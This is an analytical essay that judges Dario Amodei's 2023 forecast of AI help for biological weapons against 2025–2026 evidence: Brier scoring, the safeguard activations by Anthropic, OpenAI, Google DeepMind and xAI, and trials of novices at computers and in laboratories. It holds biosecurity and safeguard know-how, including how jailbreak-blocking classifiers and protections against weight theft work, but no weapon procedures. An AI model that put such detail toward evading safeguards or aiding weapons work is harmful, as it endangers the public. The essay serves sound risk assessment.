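The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a completely wrong one. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. If it does not happen, the score is 0.7², or 0.49.

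| Amodei's words | Probability | Score if the event happened | Score if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Substantial risk", on a low reading | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| "It could be 50-50" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Likely" | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The 50-50 version of the prediction scores 0.25 whether or not the event occurred. Someone who knew nothing about biology or AI could get the same score on any yes-or-no question by answering 50%. This version therefore gives little reason to praise Amodei if the event occurred or blame him if it didn't.

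How much credit Amodei deserves depends partly on what other informed people believed at the time. A sceptic who gave the same event a 5% chance in 2023 would score 0.90 if it happened and close to 0 if it did not. A 50-50 forecast would look much better than the sceptic's if the event happened, and worse if it did not.

Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. If Amodei believed the chance was 50% but said 70% to get the senators' attention, his expected score, by his own estimate, would have worsened from 0.25 to 0.29. The choice of reading can affect the score more. With a forecast of 0.7, choosing a reading that came true over one that did not improves the score by 0.40, so the scorer has to settle the reading first, based on the prediction's wording.

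No score for a single event can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, which can only be checked over many forecasts. Issues in Science and Technology reports that American weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain, whereas the foreign policy experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed for years were generally overconfident. Even a fairly long record can be inconclusive. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 20 independent forecasts at 70% should expect 14 of the events to happen, but could see as few as ten, which is also the most likely result for someone whose events happen only half the time. Amodei's statements in the summer of 2023 count as one forecast because they were versions of the same prediction.

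### The condition about safeguards

Amodei's forecast was about what would happen without appropriate guardrails. Once developers add them, it becomes a claim about what would have happened if they hadn't. Forecasters often treat a conditional forecast as void, neither right nor wrong, if its condition is not met.

The condition was already partly false when Amodei testified to the Senate. He said that Anthropic had trained its current model to be less likely to answer harmful biological questions and had built systems to detect users who asked them. He must therefore have meant that other developers might do nothing, or that these early measures would not be enough for later models.

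The condition makes the capability reading only slightly harder to score. Amodei told Patel that when developers train a model to behave safely, its knowledge and abilities "don't disappear", and that the model just learns not to reveal them. A developer can therefore directly test what a version without the safeguards can do. Researchers can also measure uplift by giving novices such a version and a harmless task.

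The harm reading has no such remedy, because nobody can rerun 2025 and 2026 without the safeguards. If no attack occurs, the safeguards may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent. The word "appropriate" makes the forecast even harder to score, because if an attack succeeds despite a company's safeguards, a defender of the forecast can reply that the safeguards were evidently not appropriate.

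Some real models come close to meeting the condition. Amodei warned that malicious people could build their own AI, steal a company's, or adapt an open-weight model, which anyone can download. He told the senators that a developer who controls a model can monitor its use, alter it or cut off a user, but that after an uncontrolled release "there's no ability to do that". What such models could do by 2026 is therefore directly relevant to his forecast.

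### Can such a warning ever be wrong?

A critic may say that Amodei hedged so much that no outcome could prove him wrong. If models did not acquire the capability, he could say he had only warned of a risk, and if nobody attacked, he could credit the guardrails. The first objection applies to every probabilistic forecast of a single event. According to Issues in Science and Technology, no outcome can invalidate a probability other than 0% or 100%, so a dry day does not refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain.

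Evidence could still have counted heavily against Amodei, because he forecast that a visible trend would continue. The trend would have broken if the models of 2026 had been no more reliable on the hard biological questions than those of 2023. He even described to Patel how he would explain a general failure, in which a much larger model trained in 2024 "just wasn't any better". The critic has a stronger case about harm, because that prediction was conditional and attacks are rare, so almost no outcome could count against it.

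Amodei's defenders can also reply that a warning to lawmakers, unlike a bet, is meant to identify a risk large enough to act on, and that an improbable event can pose such a risk. In the bird flu survey, the specialists put the chance of efficient spread at 10%, but they expected 15% of those infected to die. That was ample reason to prepare, and they were not wrong to worry merely because the pandemic never came.

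A rough calculation with invented figures shows how far this reply holds. Suppose a catastrophic attack would cost $200 billion, dangerous models without safeguards would bring a 2% chance of one, and safeguards would halve that chance. If the chance of dangerous models is 50%, the safeguards are worth 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 × $200 billion, or $1 billion. They are worth $400 million if the chance of dangerous models is 20% and $1.4 billion if it is 70%.

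On these figures, whether Amodei meant 20% or 70% affects the decision only for measures costing between $400 million and $1.4 billion. A $300 million testing programme is worth having whichever of his expressions a senator believed. A slowdown in AI development that costs the economy $10 billion is not worth having on any of them, which matters because Amodei acknowledged that rigorous testing standards might cause "a substantial slowdown" and that this might be necessary.

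The reply works for cheap precautions, but it depends on a figure that Amodei never gave. If the chance of an attack by people with access to dangerous models is one in 5,000 instead of one in 50, the value of the safeguards at even odds falls from $1 billion to $10 million. Anyone could also use the argument to justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough catastrophe. By this argument, Amodei could have been right to warn the Senate whether or not the capability arrived, so it can't be used to score the accuracy of his prediction.

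## Did the safeguards activated in 2025 show that the prediction had come true?

Under the precaution reading, the safeguards did show that the prediction had come true. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model under extra safeguards because they were no longer sure the model would be safe without them. Elon Musk's company xAI also added filters. None of the four announced that its model had crossed a threshold. The first three also found that their models still failed at important steps, which counts against the capability reading for that summer's models.

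### Anthropic's decision

In February 2025, 19 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its ordinary safeguards. In the system card, the testing and safety report published with the model, Anthropic judged it "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 threshold but saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), posted on 19 March, repeated that the company's models did not yet substantially raise the danger. It said they could not "reliably guide a novice malicious actor" through the key practical steps, though they were getting closer.

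On 22 May, almost 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on key tests, so the company "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards. Some outside testers had reported that the model performed "qualitatively differently" from any they had tested before. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections.

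After the February launch but before it had the results, Anthropic had largely decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections, even if it had not established that they were necessary. Opus 4 might therefore have been released under ASL-3 even with lower scores, so the activation is weaker evidence about the model than the scores are. However, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4 under the ordinary safeguards, because it had concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold.

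One part of ASL-3 is meant to stop users from getting help with a weapon. Separate language models called classifiers check what users write and what Claude answers, and block a narrow class of harmful content as it appears. At first they covered only biological weapons. They mainly target the "universal jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats a model's defences throughout a long project. They are not meant to stop users from finding single facts that anyone can look up. Slower systems review conversations afterwards, Anthropic pays outsiders who report weaknesses, and vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate research. The other part protects the model's trained parameters from theft. Anthropic uses more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access and a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems. The parameter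 files are so large that copying them out under this limit would take a long time.

### Anthropic's planning trial

In the most relevant of Anthropic's tests, described in its system card for the Claude 4 models, groups of 8 to 10 novices had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte, which employs biosecurity specialists, marked the plans.

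The control group averaged 25% of the marks and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reports as a 2.53-fold gain. This ratio compares marks, not success rates. If success means a plan without a critical failure, nobody in either group succeeded. Anthropic later wrote that the people with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer such errors, so the model did improve the plans, although the remaining errors were still enough to make them fail.

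Anthropic had decided that a gain of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a gain of five times or more would add significant risk. The result of 2.53 times was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

The error bars support that caution. Anthropic gives both averages as plus or minus 13 points but does not explain what the 13 points represent. Suppose each group had nine people. If 13 is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual marks varied, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1.7 to 3.7 times. If 13 is already the 95% margin of error on each average, the interval is about 1.4 to 4.4 times. Either way, the improvement in marks is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true gain could easily be above 2.8. The trial was too small to show that the gain was below the company's 2.8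 line, and its results were also well short of showing a fivefold gain.

The thresholds are hard to interpret. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review published by the research organisation Epoch AI, that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%. No group could reach that if marks stop at 100%, and Anthropic had not published the range of possible marks. Anthropic also gave an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. This may be the same as the average mark of 80% that, before testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had set as a sign of ASL-3 capability. If so, the Opus 4 group fell 17 points short.

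The gain also depends on the marking scheme. In the February trial, outside participants averaged 24% without Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%. One employee scored 91%, though that plan still contained critical mistakes. Anthropic put the overall gain at about 2.1 times. When Deloitte later applied an updated scheme, the figure for the same model fell by more than a quarter, to 1.53. Opus 4's 2.53 is therefore a larger advance over Claude 3.7 Sonnet than it appeared from the figures published at the time.

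### Anthropic's other tests

The remaining tests did not all point the same way.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in the planning trial | 1.70 times | 2.53 times | Up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more a significant extra risk |
| First long virology task, done by the model alone | 0.55 | 0.83 | Below 0.5 rules ASL-3 out, above 0.8 counts in favour of it |
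| Second long virology task | 0.635 | 0.72 | Same |
| Questions about biological weapons answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Safeguards at release | ASL-2 | ASL-3 | |

Opus 4 exceeded the upper limit on the first virology task, which is the closest Anthropic came to positive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. But its score of 0.83 was the best of five attempts, and a novice would not know which of the five answers to trust. Anthropic made the same point about a different test, for which it preferred the average. On the questions about weapons, Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 4 and slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them.

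Deloitte's specialists also questioned the models over three days. They saw substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but the model still made critical errors that would have stopped many people. Anthropic concluded that the model gave better answers than before in some areas and "continued to perform poorly in other key parts".

Anthropic concentrated on tests that can show a model is below a threshold. It says that tests that can show a model is above one are much harder to run and usually need trials on people. A company that mostly runs the first kind will at some point be unable to rule out the danger, but it will rarely be able to say that the danger has arrived.

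None of these tests took place in a laboratory. Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 that it had run a pilot in 2024 in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no sign that Claude helped, but even the people without it did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. The pilot was so small and its tasks so easy that it provides almost no evidence about whether a later model would help with hard ones.

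### OpenAI's decision

OpenAI followed on 17 July, eight weeks after Anthropic and eight days before the second anniversary of the hearing. It decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI called the decision precautionary.

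OpenAI activated the safeguards because it believed that a series of improvements could take a model over the threshold for High capability even if each looked minor. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High capability, and the new one was somewhat better. This is a sensible way to treat a gradual trend, but it makes the activation date partly arbitrary, because OpenAI could have defended activating the safeguards one model earlier or later.

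ChatGPT agent's test scores show how gradual the trend was. On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, it did no better than earlier models. All the models, including GPT-4o from 2024, beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent had the best score of any model OpenAI tested, but it scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions designed to require tacit knowledge, ChatGPT agent, like the other models OpenAI tested, beat most individual experts but fell short of their consensus answers.

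Outside testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found ChatGPT agent about as capable as OpenAI's earlier model o3, except on tasks that depend on finding and combining many sources. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, against an average of 1.5 for o3. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison favours the new model. The testers thought the agent's ability to search and combine sources would be particularly useful to a malicious person.

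OpenAI then asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version that would not refuse requests. They rated its success at the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They expected it to be most useful to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. An inexperienced person, such as an undergraduate with some biology, would still need practical skill and critical judgement. The model also gave wrong details that could make even a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts were most concerned about a "resourceful novice" willing to persist.

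These ratings are opinions about uplift rather than measurements. None of the biological tests that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT agent compared novices with and without the model, so OpenAI had neither a positive nor a null result on uplift to novices, the criterion for its threshold. According to *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of an index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, Anthropic was the only one of seven developers to have reported such a trial by July.

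### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind made the first declaration inside the forecast window, on 1 August 2025. Its framework sets a Critical Capability Level and a lower "alert threshold" that gives early warning. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) announced that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. The company could not yet tell whether the model had reached the Critical Capability Level, which at that time meant giving an actor with few resources significant help that substantially increased its ability to cause mass casualties.

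Google DeepMind relied mainly on eight internal and seven external experts. They estimated how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model than with web searches, and judged that the model helped substantially with some parts of the process. Outside testers found errors that only an expert would notice, the kind most likely to mislead a novice. The model did not help consistently or completely with all the key obstacles. The company added measures to block harmful answers, monitor use and disable abusive accounts.

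Three months later, in November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that further analysis had "confirmed" that Deep Think had not reached the Critical Capability Level. The company's newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did not reach even the alert threshold. But the company had revised its framework in September, and the threshold now required "additional expected harm at severe scale". Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on another, so its lower alert status most likely reflects the new definition and method, not a weaker model. Google DeepMind kept the safeguards as a precaution.

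xAI released Grok 4 in July. Fortune (2025) reported on 17 July that the company had done so without publishing a safety report. xAI then published xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, with scores far above those of human experts. On a virology test by SecureBio, the two versions of Grok 4 got 60% and 71% of the text-only questions right, against 22.1% for experts. On a test about errors in biological procedures they got 47% and 44%, against 38.4%. xAI cited these strong biological abilities as the reason for adding filters against requests for help with biological weapons. It did not name a threshold that Grok 4 might have crossed, and with the safeguards in place it rated the overall risk as low.

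xAI went further than its competitors by writing, without qualification, that frontier models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" for making biological weapons, which is close to what Amodei had predicted. But it took this claim from an outside paper, had run no trial on people, and noted that a high score on its own tests did not necessarily mean higher risk. In a separate policy document, xAI (2025) wrote only that advanced models without safeguards "could" lower the barrier.

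The safeguards stayed on for the rest of the year wherever the companies reported on them. By 5 September Anthropic was applying ASL-3 to the whole Claude Opus 4 family, including the updated Opus 4.1, but to no other models. It still described this as a precaution. The main biological tests in Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* were meant to rule out the next level, ASL-4, which suggests that the company had stopped trying to show that these models were below the ASL-3 threshold. xAI still had filters against biological weapons requests in November, according to its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

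### What the activations are evidence for

The early date of the first activation hardly matters under the precaution reading, because Anthropic still could not rule out the danger in September, inside the forecast window. Google DeepMind said the same of its own model in August. A scorer who accepts this reading can count the prediction as a hit.

The activations are weaker evidence for the other readings, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed its threshold. Suppose also that a cautious company would activate safeguards 90% of the time if the model had crossed, and 45% of the time if it was only close. After an activation, the observer should raise the probability of a crossing to 67%. If the company had more or less decided in advance, and would have activated safeguards 80% of the time when the model was only close, the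 probability rises only to 53%. Anthropic's decision in May was probably closer to the second case, given what it had resolved after February.

Under the capability reading, the prediction comes true only if a model can supply *all* the hard-to-find knowledge. The companies' findings matter more here than their decisions, and the mid-2025 findings count against the prediction. Opus 4 performed poorly in key parts of the process, ChatGPT agent gave wrong details that could waste months, and Deep Think did not get its users past every obstacle. Refusals do not explain these failures, because the companies' testers had removed them from Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, and Google DeepMind tested Deep Think without its new safeguards. The findings do not establish what models could do by July 2026, when the prediction window closed.

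The companies had one result relevant to the uplift reading, Anthropic's planning trial. It showed a real gain in the quality of written plans, larger than with any earlier Claude model, but Anthropic conceded that it was "not sure" how uplift in such a test translates to the real world. The activations don't support the harm reading.

A critic of the companies could argue that they should have acted sooner. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, says that developers maintained until May 2025 that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. It adds that the blog's author had already found their test reports too weak to support this claim. OpenAI's results give the critic's argument some support, because GPT-4o had also beaten the human average in virology. On this view, companies began in the summer of 2025 to admit uncertainty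 that had existed for some time. The precaution reading would then have come true earlier than Amodei predicted, though nobody can determine the date.

### Anthropic as forecaster and judge

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the forecast in July 2023. His company published its first threshold eight weeks later. It also designed the tests, hired the graders and chose how much gain was acceptable. Under the company's policy, Amodei was one of the two people who decided whether the case for weaker safeguards was good enough. If activating the safeguards counts as confirmation, he helped confirm his own prediction. He had reason to want this outcome, since a company that warned of a danger and then visibly guarded against it looks prescient and responsible.

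Some of the details fit the suspicion. Anthropic activated the safeguards although the result of the planning trial was within the company's own limit. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, it also revised the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect against insiders with access to the systems that handle the model's parameters. According to the post on AI Lab Watch, Anthropic presumably could not meet the older version. That is a guess about motive, but the timing is awkward for the company. The revision made ASL-3 easier to declare and did not affect how dangerous the model was.

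Other details fit poorly with the idea that Anthropic wanted to vindicate its chief executive. In March it told the public that its models still fell short. That was not what Amodei had forecast for 2025 or 2026, but it was consistent with the forecast window not having opened yet. In May Anthropic could have cited a score above its own upper limit and announced that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it chose the weaker claim. It also stressed that it might remove the safeguards later, which a company trying to prove Amodei right would have been unlikely to do.

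The objection is also weaker where outsiders checked the reasoning. Ho and Berg examined the biological tests of eight developers in June 2025 and concluded that they did not provide strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Benchmarks, sets of questions that a computer can mark, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg considered these the only tests whose reported results an outsider could clearly interpret, because the companies published too little about the others. A low benchmark score is reassuring, but a high one doesn't show how much a model would help a real attacker. They still judged Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the danger was plausible and the tests could not rule it out. However, they had to take the unpublished tests largely on trust, so they confirmed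 that the decision followed from the results Anthropic reported but not that those results were correct.

Ho and Berg also thought that developers have the opposite incentive, to test or report too little, because finding a danger creates extra work. Supporters of Anthropic similarly argue that a company would not pay for safeguards and annoy its customers over a danger it did not believe in. This argument has some force, since the safeguards block some legitimate questions from biologists. But Anthropic expected the classifiers to add only "moderate" computing costs and to affect a narrow range of traffic, and it had built much of the system before it launched Opus 4. Activating the safeguards did not keep the model off the market. Accepting such limited costs suggests that the company took the risk seriously, but it could have done so whether it put the chance of danger at 20% or 80%.

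### How independent was OpenAI's decision?

OpenAI is unlikely to have simply copied Anthropic. It had its own definition, its own staff and a different model, and it had no interest in proving Amodei right. In April, before Anthropic acted, OpenAI had already said that it expected its models to become dangerous soon, and it warned the public again in June.

Anthropic and OpenAI relied on much of the same evidence. SecureBio and Signature Science, a firm that specialises in national security, worked on tests for both. Developers across the industry use SecureBio's virology test and share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an association they set up. Google DeepMind used the same test for Deep Think, and xAI used its text-only questions. If success on such questions overstates how much a model helps with laboratory work, all four companies will have made the same mistake. OpenAI also knew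 about Anthropic's decision when it made its own. After Anthropic announced that it could not rule out the danger, a competitor with a similar model would have had trouble explaining why it could, and would have lost less business by adding safeguards than if it had acted first.

In the earlier calculation, a second activation fully independent of the first would raise the probability of a crossing from 67% to 80%. If the second company merely followed the first, the probability would stay at 67%. OpenAI's decision belongs somewhere in between, probably nearer 67%, because it brought new expert opinions but no new experiment on novices. Google DeepMind's later finding is evidence against a crossing. Its earlier "cannot rule out" had rested on similar kinds of evidence, and it is the only one of these companies that reported a firm answer by the end of 2025, which was that the model had not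 crossed the threshold.

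## What have tests on people and models shown up to late 2026?

By early 2025 the best AI models answered hard virology questions better than most virologists. In later tests, beginners with a model did several times better on computer-based biology problems than beginners with only the internet. But in the largest published laboratory trial, run in summer 2025, beginners with models were no more likely to complete the work than beginners without them. The written tests favour the capability reading of Amodei's prediction, while the laboratory trial counts against the uplift reading, at least for the models available that summer.

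### Models against experts

The best-known written test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions about methods and failed experiments. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Someone guessing would be right about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. Virologists, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except a language model or a colleague, got about 22% right.

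OpenAI's model o3 scored higher than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that its models had gone from below the experts' level to comfortably above it within a year.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw the same trend in two years of testing. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on its biology questions. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models first reached that level in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. If AISI meant 60% of the baseline score, the best model got about 61% of the answers right. AISI also found that models were up to 90% better than experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

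By late 2026, outscoring experts no longer distinguished one model from another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, compares 13 models on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with organisms that specialists consider potential weapons. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, all above the experts' 31%.

These scores are strong evidence that models know a lot of specialised biology, but not that they know everything the capability reading requires. The top model in Reflection's comparison got 39% of the questions wrong. Some of those answers may have been nearly right, since misjudging one statement makes the whole answer wrong, but a real project can also fail because of one wrong detail.

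### Beginners at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether beginners can use the biological knowledge in AI models. The team, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no scientific or technical background and answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer task, either with models or without. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

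With models, the beginners' accuracy rose sharply, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones. Accuracy itself rose by about 12 percentage points, to about 3.4 times the original rate.

| Task | Beginners with only the internet | Beginners with models |
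|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Biology task that requires programming | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

On the first two tests, the beginners with models also beat the experts' averages of 22.2% and 31%. On the long virology task, the models gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. That explanation is uncertain, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If it is right, much of a model's help to beginners comes from finding the right source.

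The result for written questions comes from ten people. Their many answers give a good estimate of how much models helped those ten, but only a rough estimate for beginners in general. Some participants in the study had experience writing prompts or evaluating models, which most beginners lack. All participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

AISI found a gain of similar size in a task closer to laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with a model were almost five times more likely than those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. AISI used a real laboratory for this test, but the fivefold figure covers only the written plans. AISI added that, in its internal studies, novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have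 a model. That statement does not measure uplift, because it does not compare them with novices who lack a model, some of whom also succeed.

### The laboratory trial

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* calls uplift studies on biological tasks the strongest kind of evidence. Until 2025, the public ones that involved hands-on work had at most ten participants or were short. The research organisation Active Site ran the first large one, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half were in subjects related to biology.

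Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with language models and 76 to a group with only the internet. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They received safety training and a short course in using language models, but no scientific instruction. They had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The group with models could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

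The trial's main measure, chosen before it started, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models making beginners much less successful or more than twice as successful.

The clearest sign that models helped came in cell culture, the task of keeping living cells growing. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was significant. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because the researchers tested four single tasks this way. If models made no difference to any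 of them and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would still be about 19%. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues found a more consistent advantage in partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps in the work, a larger share of the group with models reached that step. They also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

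### How much does a null result rule out?

Too few people succeeded in the trial for it to reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise beginners' success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

However, the researchers had expected a much bigger effect, with 18.8% of people succeeding without models and 40.4% with them, a gain of more than 21 percentage points. If the success rate without models is taken as 6.6%, the top of the confidence interval corresponds to a rate of about 17% with them, a gain of less than 11 points. The interval therefore excludes both the gain the researchers expected and the 15 points that METR gives as an example of a larger uplift that would matter for policy.

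A gain of 15 points would be a reasonable minimum for Amodei's phrase "greatly widen the range of actors", and the models of summer 2025 fell short of it. The trial began a month before the forecast window opened and ended four weeks after it opened, so its results cover the start of Amodei's two to three years but not July 2026.

The trial's funders included the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum, through which Anthropic co-sponsored it. The forum also had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Companies might welcome a result that makes their products look less dangerous, but the funders had little opportunity to influence the main comparison, because the researchers registered their main measure in advance and an independent statistician assigned people to the groups.

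### Missing skill or bad advice?

The models in the trial were of the same generation as those Zhang and colleagues used, so differences between models cannot explain why they helped so much at a computer and so little in the laboratory. The traditional explanation is that beginners lack tacit skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation because a video can show how a procedure should look. But more than half of the people without models succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit skill.

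In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offer a different explanation. They and a colleague reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks of the participants who had models in a joint project of SecureBio and RAND. They focused on a task in which participants first had to make a design choice using only a computer, then carry out the design by hand.

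Rodriguez and colleagues counted 29 people whose final attempt could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people made the right choice, because they had asked for the right materials. By that count only 21% succeeded, so the work by hand looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that they often used those.

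If all 60 people who asked for materials had received correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the design right may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that the models' mistakes prevented a good part of the group's possible gain.

If the obstacle was tacit, hands-on skill, the models may already have had the knowledge, and the capability reading of Amodei's prediction could be right even though the uplift reading was wrong. If the obstacle was wrong advice, the models of mid-2025 failed at a step that required only knowledge, which is evidence against the capability reading for that summer. In that case, though, better models could remove the obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these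 mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, and they expect future trials to find greater uplift.

### Is tacit skill overrated?

Some specialists doubt that the practical barrier was ever as high as others assume. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that the AI models of 2024 had already raised the risk. They cite a Norwegian extremist who taught himself enough chemistry to make an explosive, and argue that language models can put into words what makes such projects succeed. They also asked three 2024 models about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate.

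If Brent and McKelvey are right, the dangerous capability arrived even earlier than Amodei predicted. Their evidence is thin for such a strong conclusion. They tested what models could tell a questioner who knew what to ask, but didn't measure whether a beginner could use the answers. The case of one self-taught extremist shows that such a project is possible, but not how many others have tried and failed. The Active Site trial is evidence against their conclusion, because the beginners in that trial had newer models and still often ended up with the wrong design.

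*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written in October 2026 by Jia, Bostock, Mak and four SecureBio colleagues, draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. It argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The trial partly supports this argument, since many beginners learned one basic skill within eight weeks, but few could do everything the project required.

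The Active Site participants were also not the people most likely to benefit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the trial, prior experience of biology did not noticeably change how much models helped with cell culture, but this is weak evidence because nearly all the participants were inexperienced.

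### Other reasons why written tests mislead

Many users failed to draw out what the models knew. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often did better than beginners using them. On one test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2%, while beginners with models scored 25.3%. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask why an experiment looks wrong. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used models more or uploaded more images did better at cell culture, so more use alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

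In most tests, experts write the questions, include the relevant facts and use the correct terms. A beginner in the lab often does not know which facts are relevant. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, existing tests also use charts and images that scientists have selected for publication, while everyday work produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI built 100 new tasks from raw data to close this gap.

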